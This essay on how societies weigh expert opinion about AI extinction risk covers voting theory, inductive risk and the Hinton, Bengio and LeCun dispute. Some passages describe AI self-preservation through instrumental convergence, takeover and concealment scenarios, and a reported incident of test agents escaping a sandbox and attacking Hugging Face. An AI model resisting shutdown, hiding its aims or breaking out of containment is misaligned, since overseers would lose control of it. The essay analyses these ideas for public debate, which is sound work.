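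Under this rule, people who know more get more weight, and anyone who is right more than half the time still gets some. Someone who is right exactly half the time gets none, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the rule treats her yes as a no, which no government could justify to her. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed a gentler system that gave everyone at least one vote and gave extra votes to people with more education or more demanding occupations. Mulligan thinks Mill's system was close to the best in theory, but admits he has no idea whether it would produce better government in practice.

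The weights are also hard to estimate, and on human extinction nobody has a track record to estimate them from. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) studied how to weight voters whose competence has to be estimated from their records, and showed that no single rule is best for every group. Short records can produce extreme weights. A forecaster who has made three predictions, all correct, has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and the formula gives her an infinite weight. For such cases they analysed a more cautious rule, which subtracts one half from the estimated accuracy and uses the result as the weight. Nobody's weight can then exceed one half, but the group can no longer take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

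Whoever estimates the weights has power over everyone else's vote, so Estlund's question comes up again. It matters much less if the weights are used only to decide how much to believe each person. A committee member can privately give the virologist's opinion seven times the weight of the bus driver's on a question about viruses without making the virologist anyone's boss.

### When errors are shared

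Condorcet's theorem and the best weights both require independent errors. Voters who never speak to one another can still fail this condition, because they may have relied on the same evidence. Suppose 101 people judge whether a model is safe, and all of them rely on one published test. Such a test is sound in four cases out of five, and each person then has a 65% chance of being right. In the fifth case it is misleading, and the chance drops to 15%. On average each person is still right 55% of the time, as before. But the majority is nearly always right when the test is sound and nearly always wrong when it isn't, so it is right about 80% of the time. Even a million people relying on this test would be wrong in one case out of five, whereas a thousand independent voters would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

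Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared causes of error. In this version, large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. However many people join, the crowd's accuracy is limited by the evidence available to it.

Giving more weight to knowledgeable people does not solve the problem of experts relying on the same evidence, and it can make it worse. If ten highly rated researchers all trust the same flawed test, the formula counts one piece of evidence ten times, with a large weight each time. The independence of expert opinions on AI therefore matters as much as the quality of each opinion. Forbidding experts to talk to each other would not help much, because discussion usually improves each person's judgement even as it makes their judgements more alike.

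### Breaking up the question

The mathematics also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. "Is this AI project too dangerous?" doesn't clearly have one, because it combines several questions. If a company wants to release a model that is good at biology, they might be:

- **What can the system do?** Could it guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus?
- **What will it tend to do?** Would it refuse to help, or could a determined user talk it round?
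- **How would harm follow?** Could that user get the materials, and would the virus spread before anyone contained it?
- **How bad would it be?** Would it kill thousands of people, or billions?
- **What risk is acceptable?** How much danger are the model's benefits worth?

The first three questions have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet, and different specialists know about each. Multiplying the answers gives the risk. If the model has a 50% chance of being capable, a 20% chance of helping if it is capable, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it helps, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Errors multiply too, so if each true figure is twice the estimate, the risk is 8%.

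How bad a catastrophe would be is partly a factual question. Specialists can estimate the deaths, but they can't say how much worse it would be to lose all future generations as well. The bus driver has as good a claim as anyone to be heard on what risk is acceptable.

A panel can reach a different conclusion if it votes on each question separately. Imagine that a virologist, a tester of AI models and an economist will call a model dangerous only if it is both capable of helping and willing to. The virologist thinks it is capable but would refuse. The tester thinks it would agree to help, but that its instructions wouldn't work. The economist thinks it is both capable and willing. If they vote on whether the model is dangerous, they decide by two to one that it isn't. If they vote separately on whether it is capable and whether it is willing, a majority says yes to each, so they conclude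 that it is dangerous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures, and explains that their relative reliability depends on what the members are competent to judge. Here the virologist is more credible on viruses and the tester on behaviour, and their judgments on those subjects together support the finding of danger. Each voted against that finding because of a belief about the other's subject.

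### One probability, two decisions

People who agree on every factual question may still disagree about what to do. Let *C* be the loss from taking a precaution, such as delaying a model for a year, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *p* the probability that it happens without the precaution. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so a precaution that removes the danger is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

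Suppose two ministers both accept the estimate of 1%. One thinks a year's delay would do great harm, because patients would wait longer for new medicines, and she judges a catastrophe to be 50 times as bad. Her threshold for delay is 1/50, or 2%, so she lets the company go ahead. The other also counts the people who would never be born, and judges a catastrophe to be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. His threshold is 0.1%, so he votes for the delay. If the delay would only halve the danger, both thresholds double, and the ministers still disagree.

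Better forecasting would end the ministers' disagreement only if it moved the estimate above 2%, where both would choose the delay, or below 0.1%, where neither would. Between those figures, they would still disagree however precise the estimate was, and would have to argue about *C* and *L* instead. Some of that argument is factual, such as how many patients a delay would harm, but how much future generations matter is not a factual question. The calculation also leaves out consent, which some people would require however favourable the result.

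### How small a chance can be ignored?

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used similar reasoning to criticise people who dismiss talk of extinction from AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main target was a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. Price replied that the editors could not have the expertise to be as certain as their dismissal required, particularly when some of the field's leading scientists disagreed.

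Price used aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident. He suggested this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species from AI. He concluded that the burden of proof falls much more heavily on people who want to dismiss the danger, and that we should be sceptical of those who are too dismissive, even if they are experts.

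It isn't clear what corresponds to one flight. It could be the release of one model, or a year of the whole industry's work. Airlines can measure a risk of one in 10 million from their accident records, but nobody can measure so small a risk for a technology with no record of such accidents.

A more serious problem is that Price's slogan includes the size of the harm but not the cost of preventing it. By the *C*/*L* rule, a threshold of one in 10 million is right when the loss is 10 million times the cost. If the loss is the eight billion people now alive, that threshold justifies a precaution that costs up to 800 lives. Reading the safety researcher's report costs far less, so Price is surely right that the committee should read it. Halting AI development for a decade might cost far more if AI would have sped up the discovery of medicines, and the threshold would then be higher. Delay might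 also carry catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, and Price's low threshold would apply to those too. Price's argument therefore supports considering these warnings much more strongly than it supports giving the people who make them control over the decision.

### Why the split is not clean

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep values out of their work, which would complicate the division between specialists estimating *p* and everyone else deciding about *C* and *L*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis,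 or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, has developed the argument that scientists have the same duty as doctors and judges to consider what their errors would do to people. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having in order to miss as few real ones as possible. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

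Suppose a tester asks 200 volunteers to attempt a harmless task that resembles one step in making a virus, and lets half of them use an AI model. Twelve of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with 7 of the 100 without it. The model may have helped, or the difference may be chance. The tester risks missing a real danger if she reports that the model gives no meaningful help, and may needlessly delay a useful product if she reports that it does. She can't choose between the reports without some view of which mistake is worse, so her answer to "what can the system do?" depends partly on her values.

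The tester should publish her numbers so that the committee can draw its own conclusion. But those numbers depend on how many volunteers she recruited, how long she gave them and which step she chose to imitate, and each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely than the other. A committee with forty such reports to read will also want her verdict. She can at least tell its members which mistake she tried harder to avoid.

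Specialists also choose what to investigate. If a company's testers spend a year measuring how much chatbots help with viruses, and nobody studies what chatbots do to lonely teenagers, the committee will have precise figures about the viruses and only anecdotes about the teenagers. Its members may then treat the virus risk as more serious just because somebody measured it.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

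The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed that citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade one against another, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. On AI, citizens might decide that they want better medicine from it but will accept almost no added risk of a pandemic. Specialists would then decide which tests and restrictions achieve that. Citizens wouldn't have to master every public question, which Lippmann thought impossible, and experts wouldn't be in charge, because they would be working towards goals that citizens set.

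The proposal depends on citizens being able to state their aims precisely enough to guide anyone. "Safe AI that benefits everybody" is compatible with nearly every policy, including opposite ones. The two ministers disagreed about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and few people could answer that before learning what the delay would involve. Means also matter in themselves. Monitoring every user of a powerful model might be the most effective way to prevent its misuse, but someone who cares about privacy won't see that choice as merely technical.

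Citizens also need a way to tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims they were given. If a regulator approves a model and nothing goes wrong, the public can't tell whether that was good judgement or luck. A regulator that cares more about national competitiveness than about safety may, for years, make decisions that look the same as those of one that puts safety first.

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a limited epistocracy that would leave citizens more of the choice. Expert institutions would have authority over particular problems, but could only issue directives that leave citizens several workable options. A panel on AI might set out three licensing schemes, with the cost and remaining danger of each, and let the public or its representatives choose. Choosing among schemes is easier than stating an aim in the abstract, because people can see what they would be giving up. But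 the experts would still write the list, and if they offered three speeds of development and no way to stop, they would have settled the largest question themselves, which is whether development should continue.

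## Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

If citizens and experts are to divide the work, someone has to say who the experts are. This is easy for bridges, because structural engineers all study roughly the same subject, and when a bridge collapses, other engineers can usually work out whose calculations were wrong. AI risk has no such profession, because each way AI could cause harm involves several subjects.

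Judging the danger that a chatbot will help someone start an epidemic takes an engineer, a security specialist, a virologist and an epidemiologist. A detective who has investigated poisoners may know better than any of them how often such people give up halfway. A bank investigator might know the most about fraud with cloned voices. Nobody has seen humans lose control of AI, so it isn't clear which existing profession comes closest to having the relevant expertise.

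### The people who build it

On one view, only people who build AI are competent to judge its dangers. This view has some merit, because someone who has trained large models has watched them fail hundreds of times and knows which failures disappear with more training and which keep coming back. A person without that experience may mistake a company's advertising or a film for evidence. Some sceptics say, more rudely, that AI safety researchers can't code.

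In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, lists that remark among the biased objections to his field. He thinks the public listens to the wrong experts. Most AI researchers specialize in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and he argues that skill in developing AI is different from skill in making it safe and secure. Someone who knows everything about cement, he writes, isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, though both matter in a building.

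Comparing AI safety researchers to people who place emergency exits is fair as far as skill goes. An engineer tries to make a system work for ordinary users, while a security specialist looks for the one user who can make it misbehave. Cryptographers have long distrusted ciphers that only their inventors have tried to break. But people who place emergency exits can learn from real fires. AI safety researchers can test today's models and catch them misbehaving, but they have no similar evidence about a system far more capable than any human, so their claim to know better than the builders is weaker for such a system.

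Yampolskiy also describes sceptics as people who doubt the scientific consensus of the AI safety community. Few people take up AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so the community's agreement about the danger is partly a result of who joins it.

Listening only to the people who build AI wouldn't settle the matter either, because they disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale at 10% to 20%, while LeCun calls it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. Hinton adds that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess from gut feeling. If he is right, knowing how neural networks work has done little to narrow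 the range of estimates.

### Doing the work and following the conversation

Collins and Evans sort experts by what they can do, and would give scientists a technical say only within their own specialism. People with *contributory expertise* know enough to advance a field. People with *interactional expertise* know enough to hold an informed conversation with its specialists, though they couldn't do the work themselves. Collins, who spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, tested his own interactional expertise in an experiment reported in 2006. He and a physicist answered the same questions, and nine specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and the other two mistook Collins for the physicist.

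In the hypothetical inquiry, the virologist has contributory expertise in viruses, so she can judge a set of laboratory instructions. To judge the chatbot that wrote them, she also needs interactional expertise in AI. Otherwise she may not think to ask whether the testers switched off its safeguards, or how many attempts they made before it produced anything useful. The AI researcher likewise needs interactional expertise in virology. A committee with few seats may do better with a moderately distinguished virologist who has spent a year talking to AI testers than with a highly distinguished one who hasn't.

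Once a society accepts that expertise and certificates don't always go together, it has to decide where expertise ends. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension, and they draw the line at real specialist ability. That ability is hard to recognize in AI risk. Physicists know that a colleague has contributed something when they can use it and it holds up in their experiments. A paper on how a superhuman AI might escape control can impress everyone who works on the question, but none of them can check it against an actual case. Contributions to astrology are judged in much the same way, by whether they impress other astrologers. Collins and Evans's classification of expertise is useful for judging how well someone has mastered a field, but much less so for judging how much is known in that field.

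### Trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named a common failing of experts. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills to judge well. Linus Pauling, for example, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but clinical trials did not support its use.

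In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) makes a similar charge against AI researchers who predict catastrophe. He was responding to an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. Huang replied that Hinton had been wrong before. Cantrill thought Huang should have explained why Hinton had been wrong, which Cantrill attributes to Hinton making claims far outside his own field.

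His example is a remark Hinton made at a conference in Toronto in 2016. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than they could within five years. According to the fuller quotation in The New Republic, he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official American projections that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

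Cantrill says Hinton made the mistake because he never asked what radiologists do. They do much more than interpret images, so a machine that speeds up interpretation leaves them more time to use their knowledge for patients.

Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the remark into a forecast and a piece of advice. The forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise, and Gans thinks it was right about the direction of change. The advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise. These might include who is liable for a missed tumour, or how many more scans doctors order once reading them becomes cheap. Some people took the advice seriously. A young physician writing in the New Republic knows a few who chose other careers because of such predictions.

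One bad forecast can't show how reliable Hinton is in general, but it does support Gans's narrower point that a scientist can understand a machine very well and still misjudge what will happen once others start using it. Many warnings about AI involve that kind of prediction.

Ballantyne points out that some questions belong to several fields at once. Almost everyone who answers such a question alone is trespassing, so he recommends lower confidence and more collaboration across fields. Whether AI could cause human extinction is one of these questions. Hinton trespasses if he predicts how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, and a virologist trespasses if she says what AI will never manage in her laboratory. Cantrill also trespasses when he assures readers that specialists think fears of AI-designed viruses are misplaced, citing a single social-media post as evidence of their opinion.

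His remedy is to consult experts on every route by which AI might do physical harm, such as computer security, viruses or nuclear weapons. He compares this to the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, which sends a team from many disciplines because a crash may involve several kinds of failure.

Those investigators, however, arrive after the crash and can use the wreckage to work out which specialists they need. Choosing specialists before a catastrophe requires guessing how it would happen. The remedy also suits some fears better than others. Someone who fears an AI-designed virus can consult a virologist, but someone who fears that an AI will stop people from switching it off has to consult AI researchers, the group whose authority Cantrill wants to reduce.

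### A study without AI experts

Cantrill recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a serious look at these routes. It came from RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Its authors, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, consulted eleven of RAND's own experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They asked what an AI would have to be able to do to kill everyone, and consulted no AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop.

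Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it for three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** Engineered pathogens were a plausible threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
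- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

On any route, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on after society had collapsed. The team concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

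One advantage of leaving out AI experts is that the finding will outlast most others about AI risk. The blast and fallout from 12,000 warheads are the same whoever launches them, so a breakthrough in AI next month wouldn't make that calculation out of date.

But the study can't show how likely extinction is. That would require estimating whether AI will acquire the four abilities, a question the team set aside. They also didn't ask whether an AI would try to cause extinction, and they excluded every disaster that left survivors, even the collapse of civilization. Cantrill thinks the study deserves considerably more weight than the forecasts of doom from leading AI companies. The two are hard to compare, though, because RAND worked out what extinction would require without predicting what AI will be able to do. Vermeer also advises against shutting down AI development, because people care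 a great deal about its benefits. He may be right, but expertise in pathogens or warheads gives no special authority on that question.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns about threats to human survival, called the subject "precisely our expertise" in its reply, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a far more capable AI would have no reason to keep to RAND's three routes. The AI might take power first, which requires far fewer deaths. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control of the world, an AI could kill everyone later, by any method and at any speed.

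The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the Netherlands. An AI would need a substitute. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media or hire them, but does not show that this would be enough. One reader answered that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that critics should start by naming a method it had missed.

That request is reasonable, but it is awkward for anyone who believes that a superhuman AI would think of things people can't. A specialist's sense of what is impossible comes largely from watching other people try. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game of Go after playing a move that a commentator of the highest professional rank called very strange. Such surprises may be fewer or slower to come in biology, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times, whereas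 an AI that designs viruses has to wait for someone to grow them. A virologist can say what slows down a laboratory today, but how far AI could get round those delays is partly a question about AI, and no expert can assess a method that nobody has thought of.

### What AI researchers know about safety

If building AI and judging its dangers are different skills, many AI researchers should be unfamiliar with safety research. Field (2025) tested this by surveying 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) To qualify, respondents needed either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.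 Others were doctoral students or Field's LinkedIn contacts, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

The answers fell into two clusters. In one, AI is a tool that people can control. Respondents who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. In the other, advanced AI is an agent that may escape control and develop a drive to preserve itself. These are tendencies, so one person could hold some beliefs from each.

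About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. A person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want the people who build the technology to look into it.

Field also asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system for designing medicines and a system for winning at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. Each would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, though nobody had programmed it to want either. Much of the worry about losing control of AI rests on this argument. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard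 of it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't fit the detailed results.)

Respondents who knew the safety concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are, 15% thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

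That would support Yampolskiy, but the survey can't establish it, because people choose what to read, and someone who already worries about AI is more likely to look up instrumental convergence. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer Field's email. Some of the correlations were also weak. The one between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

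Field included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. But five minutes of reading is a weak test. A better one would randomly assign some students to a full course on AI safety and compare their opinions with the other students' opinions a year later.

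Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some of the harder ideas in machine learning, as the builders complain. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, too few to prove much about the group in general.

### What the entry rule does

Field's rule admitted people who knew machine learning, whether or not they had thought about its dangers, while the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* looked for people who knew about those dangers. Its organizers drew up a list from conferences and publications, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people put themselves forward. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Of the 227 who gave an employer,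 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organizations, 12 for governments, and only nine for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

Participants estimated the harm from whichever of 24 AI risks they claimed expertise in. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more if nobody introduced new safeguards. The highest average estimates were about 21%, for AI with dangerous capabilities and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimates were still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. Participants judged the public and AI users to be among the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI.

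These figures are alarming, but "catastrophe" covered much more than extinction. A cyberattack that cost banks more than $100 billion and killed nobody would have counted. The organizers also warn that they chose people for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues.

Of the 272 panel members, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. People can claim to understand AI-assisted weapons without having spent years working on viruses or missiles, so the panel would probably not satisfy Cantrill. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel picked their three greatest worries from the full list, but twentieth in the severity ranking, which was based on the people who claimed to know about each risk. The questions also differed, so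 the change of judges may not explain the whole gap.

The organizers admitted people based on either experience or publications. Requiring both would have removed 44 people, nearly all for having too few publications. The experience test is described in two ways, as two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI research lab, and as two years of work on AI risk. An engineer who has spent a decade making models faster might qualify under the first description but would not under the second.

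The five applicants to the invented inquiry would fare very differently under the rules of these studies:

| Applicant | Field's survey | Delphi study | RAND extinction study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning AI researcher | In | Depends on the wording | Out |
| Self-taught safety researcher | Probably out | In | Out |
| Virologist | Out | Out, unless she has also worked on AI risk | Right field, but she would have to work at RAND |
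| Former AI company employee | In, if she worked on machine learning | In, if she worked on AI risk for two years | Out |
| Bus driver | Out | Out | Out |

RAND itself has used nearly opposite rules. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy which laws and policies would make catastrophes less likely. Each rule suits its study's question, because how AI companies work affects whether a law would change their behaviour but not how many people would survive a nuclear war. But the second study also covered the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and a few of the first study's six biotechnologists might have been useful on that topic.

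## How can an outsider decide which expert to believe?

Even a committee that chooses the right kinds of expert may hear two of them contradict each other, and its members usually can't check the science themselves. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice in this position can have good reasons for believing one expert over another. He thought this was sometimes possible, and considered five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, third parties' appraisals of the two experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

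An outsider can start with the experts' arguments, but these usually depend on claims that only other experts can check, which Goldman calls esoteric. A novice can still learn from watching the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even without understanding the answers. But Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can sound better informed than a real authority.

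He treats appraisals, including credentials, as a kind of agreement. Examiners award a degree to people who have mastered what the examiners believe, so the degree is no more reliable than those beliefs.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. This doesn't prove the companies' researchers were wrong, since companies may sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. If all its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding, a novice who gets a second opinion from another member will hear the same exaggeration.

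Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such forecasts right must know something that others don't. This test works for some forecasts about AI, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to check who had predicted it.

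The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into a procedure for ordinary citizens in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). A citizen first checks how close a scientist's training and research are to the question. The citizen then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of quoting opponents misleadingly, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Finally, the citizen finds out whether the scientists who pass these checks agree. Anderson showed that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily do this for global warming. Surveys still found that public opinion lagged behind the scientific consensus, so an easy test doesn't help much if people don't use it or don't accept the result. The last step is a problem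 for AI, because the scientists who pass the earlier checks disagree.

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

The best-known example is the disagreement among the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within a few decades, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He was answering Jensen Huang, who had complained that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist said it. Hinton said he wasn't making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious could happen, and that nobody would get into a car after hearing it had a 10% chance of rolling over. A month earlier, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he had told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable guess but that nobody knew how to estimate it properly. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years,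 and now thought it might come within ten.

His main argument, which Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, is that one of the subgoals an AI works out for itself might be to get rid of people. This is a version of instrumental convergence.

Bengio sides with Hinton. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe both men as outspoken about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own.

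LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He explained why in Seoul that October, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know, and that developers can adjust it to prevent dangerous answers. He thinks developing AI with suitable safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He also expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, without an all-powerful AI suddenly appearing.

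An outsider can't check most of this, but can see which of LeCun's reasons address Hinton's concerns. Pointing out the limits of today's AI doesn't answer a worry about the next ten years. LeCun's comparison with jets depends on somebody adopting suitable standards, and Hinton is also calling for stronger regulation. Their main disagreement is about whether progress will be gradual, because if AI improves slowly, people can learn from small accidents before they face large ones. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software matters here because AI is itself software, and systems that are good at writing software could speed up their own development.

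Hinton's argument has gaps as well. An AI that adopted a harmful subgoal would still need the means to carry it out. He also told the BBC that it would be foolish to put the risk at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Both men have commented on an event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton saw this as science fiction coming true. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. The two explanations are compatible. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. But OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which makes the attack less surprising. An outsider can work this out without technical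 knowledge, but needs an expert to say whether the same thing would happen in a better sandbox.

The rest of Goldman's list helps less. Appraisals don't distinguish between the three men, because they won the same prize for the same work. Their most famous success doesn't either. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how far to trust them, credits all three with backing neural networks through years when most of the field preferred other methods. It adds that they did so because neural networks resemble the brain, which is probably not why the networks work, and that none of the three foresaw the speed of AI's recent progress.

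As for interests, LeCun considers the language models behind today's chatbots a dead end, and his company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Bengio runs an organization that has more reason to exist if AI is dangerous. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely.

An expert's change of mind may be more informative. In 2015 LeCun wrote that people should think about the risk of an AI uprising even if it was very unlikely and far off, but that "we have quite a bit of time". He cited Bengio in support. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about that risk. Scientists have a strong motive not to conclude that their life's work might kill everyone, so it is some evidence of the risk when one of them does. It isn't decisive, because people can overreact to a surprise, and a famous scientist who warns of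 disaster gets a lot of attention.

### Counting heads

Two of the three prize-winners are worried, but how much weight that majority deserves depends on how its members reached their opinions.

Suppose each expert is three times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. A committee starts with even odds on a claim and hears five experts endorse it. If the experts reached their opinions independently, each endorsement triples the odds, bringing them to 243 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. But if four of the experts are only repeating the first, their endorsements add no evidence, because they would have repeated her whether or not she was right. The odds then stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

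Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, and a novice who has already heard the guru still learns nothing from any of them. Goldman proved a more general result. If expert *X* has endorsed a claim *H*, then *Y*'s endorsement adds support only if

P(*Y* endorses *H* | *X* endorses *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* endorses *H* | *X* endorses *H*, and *H* is false).

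*Y*'s agreement with *X* adds evidence only if *Y* is more likely to agree when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. How often *Y* agrees overall doesn't matter. Someone who agrees with *X* only 40% of the time still adds no evidence if they agree equally often whether *X* is right or wrong.

Most experts fall between following others and judging fully independently. Suppose the other four each read the first expert's reasons and look for mistakes, and each endorses her claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. If they check separately, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. With all four endorsements, the odds are 3 × 1.5⁴, or about 15 to 1, which is less than the 27 to 1 that three independent experts would provide.

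A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent experts support a claim, the odds in its favour are 27 to 1. Ten opponents who all repeat one leader count as only one expert, so they reduce the odds to 9 to 1. Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

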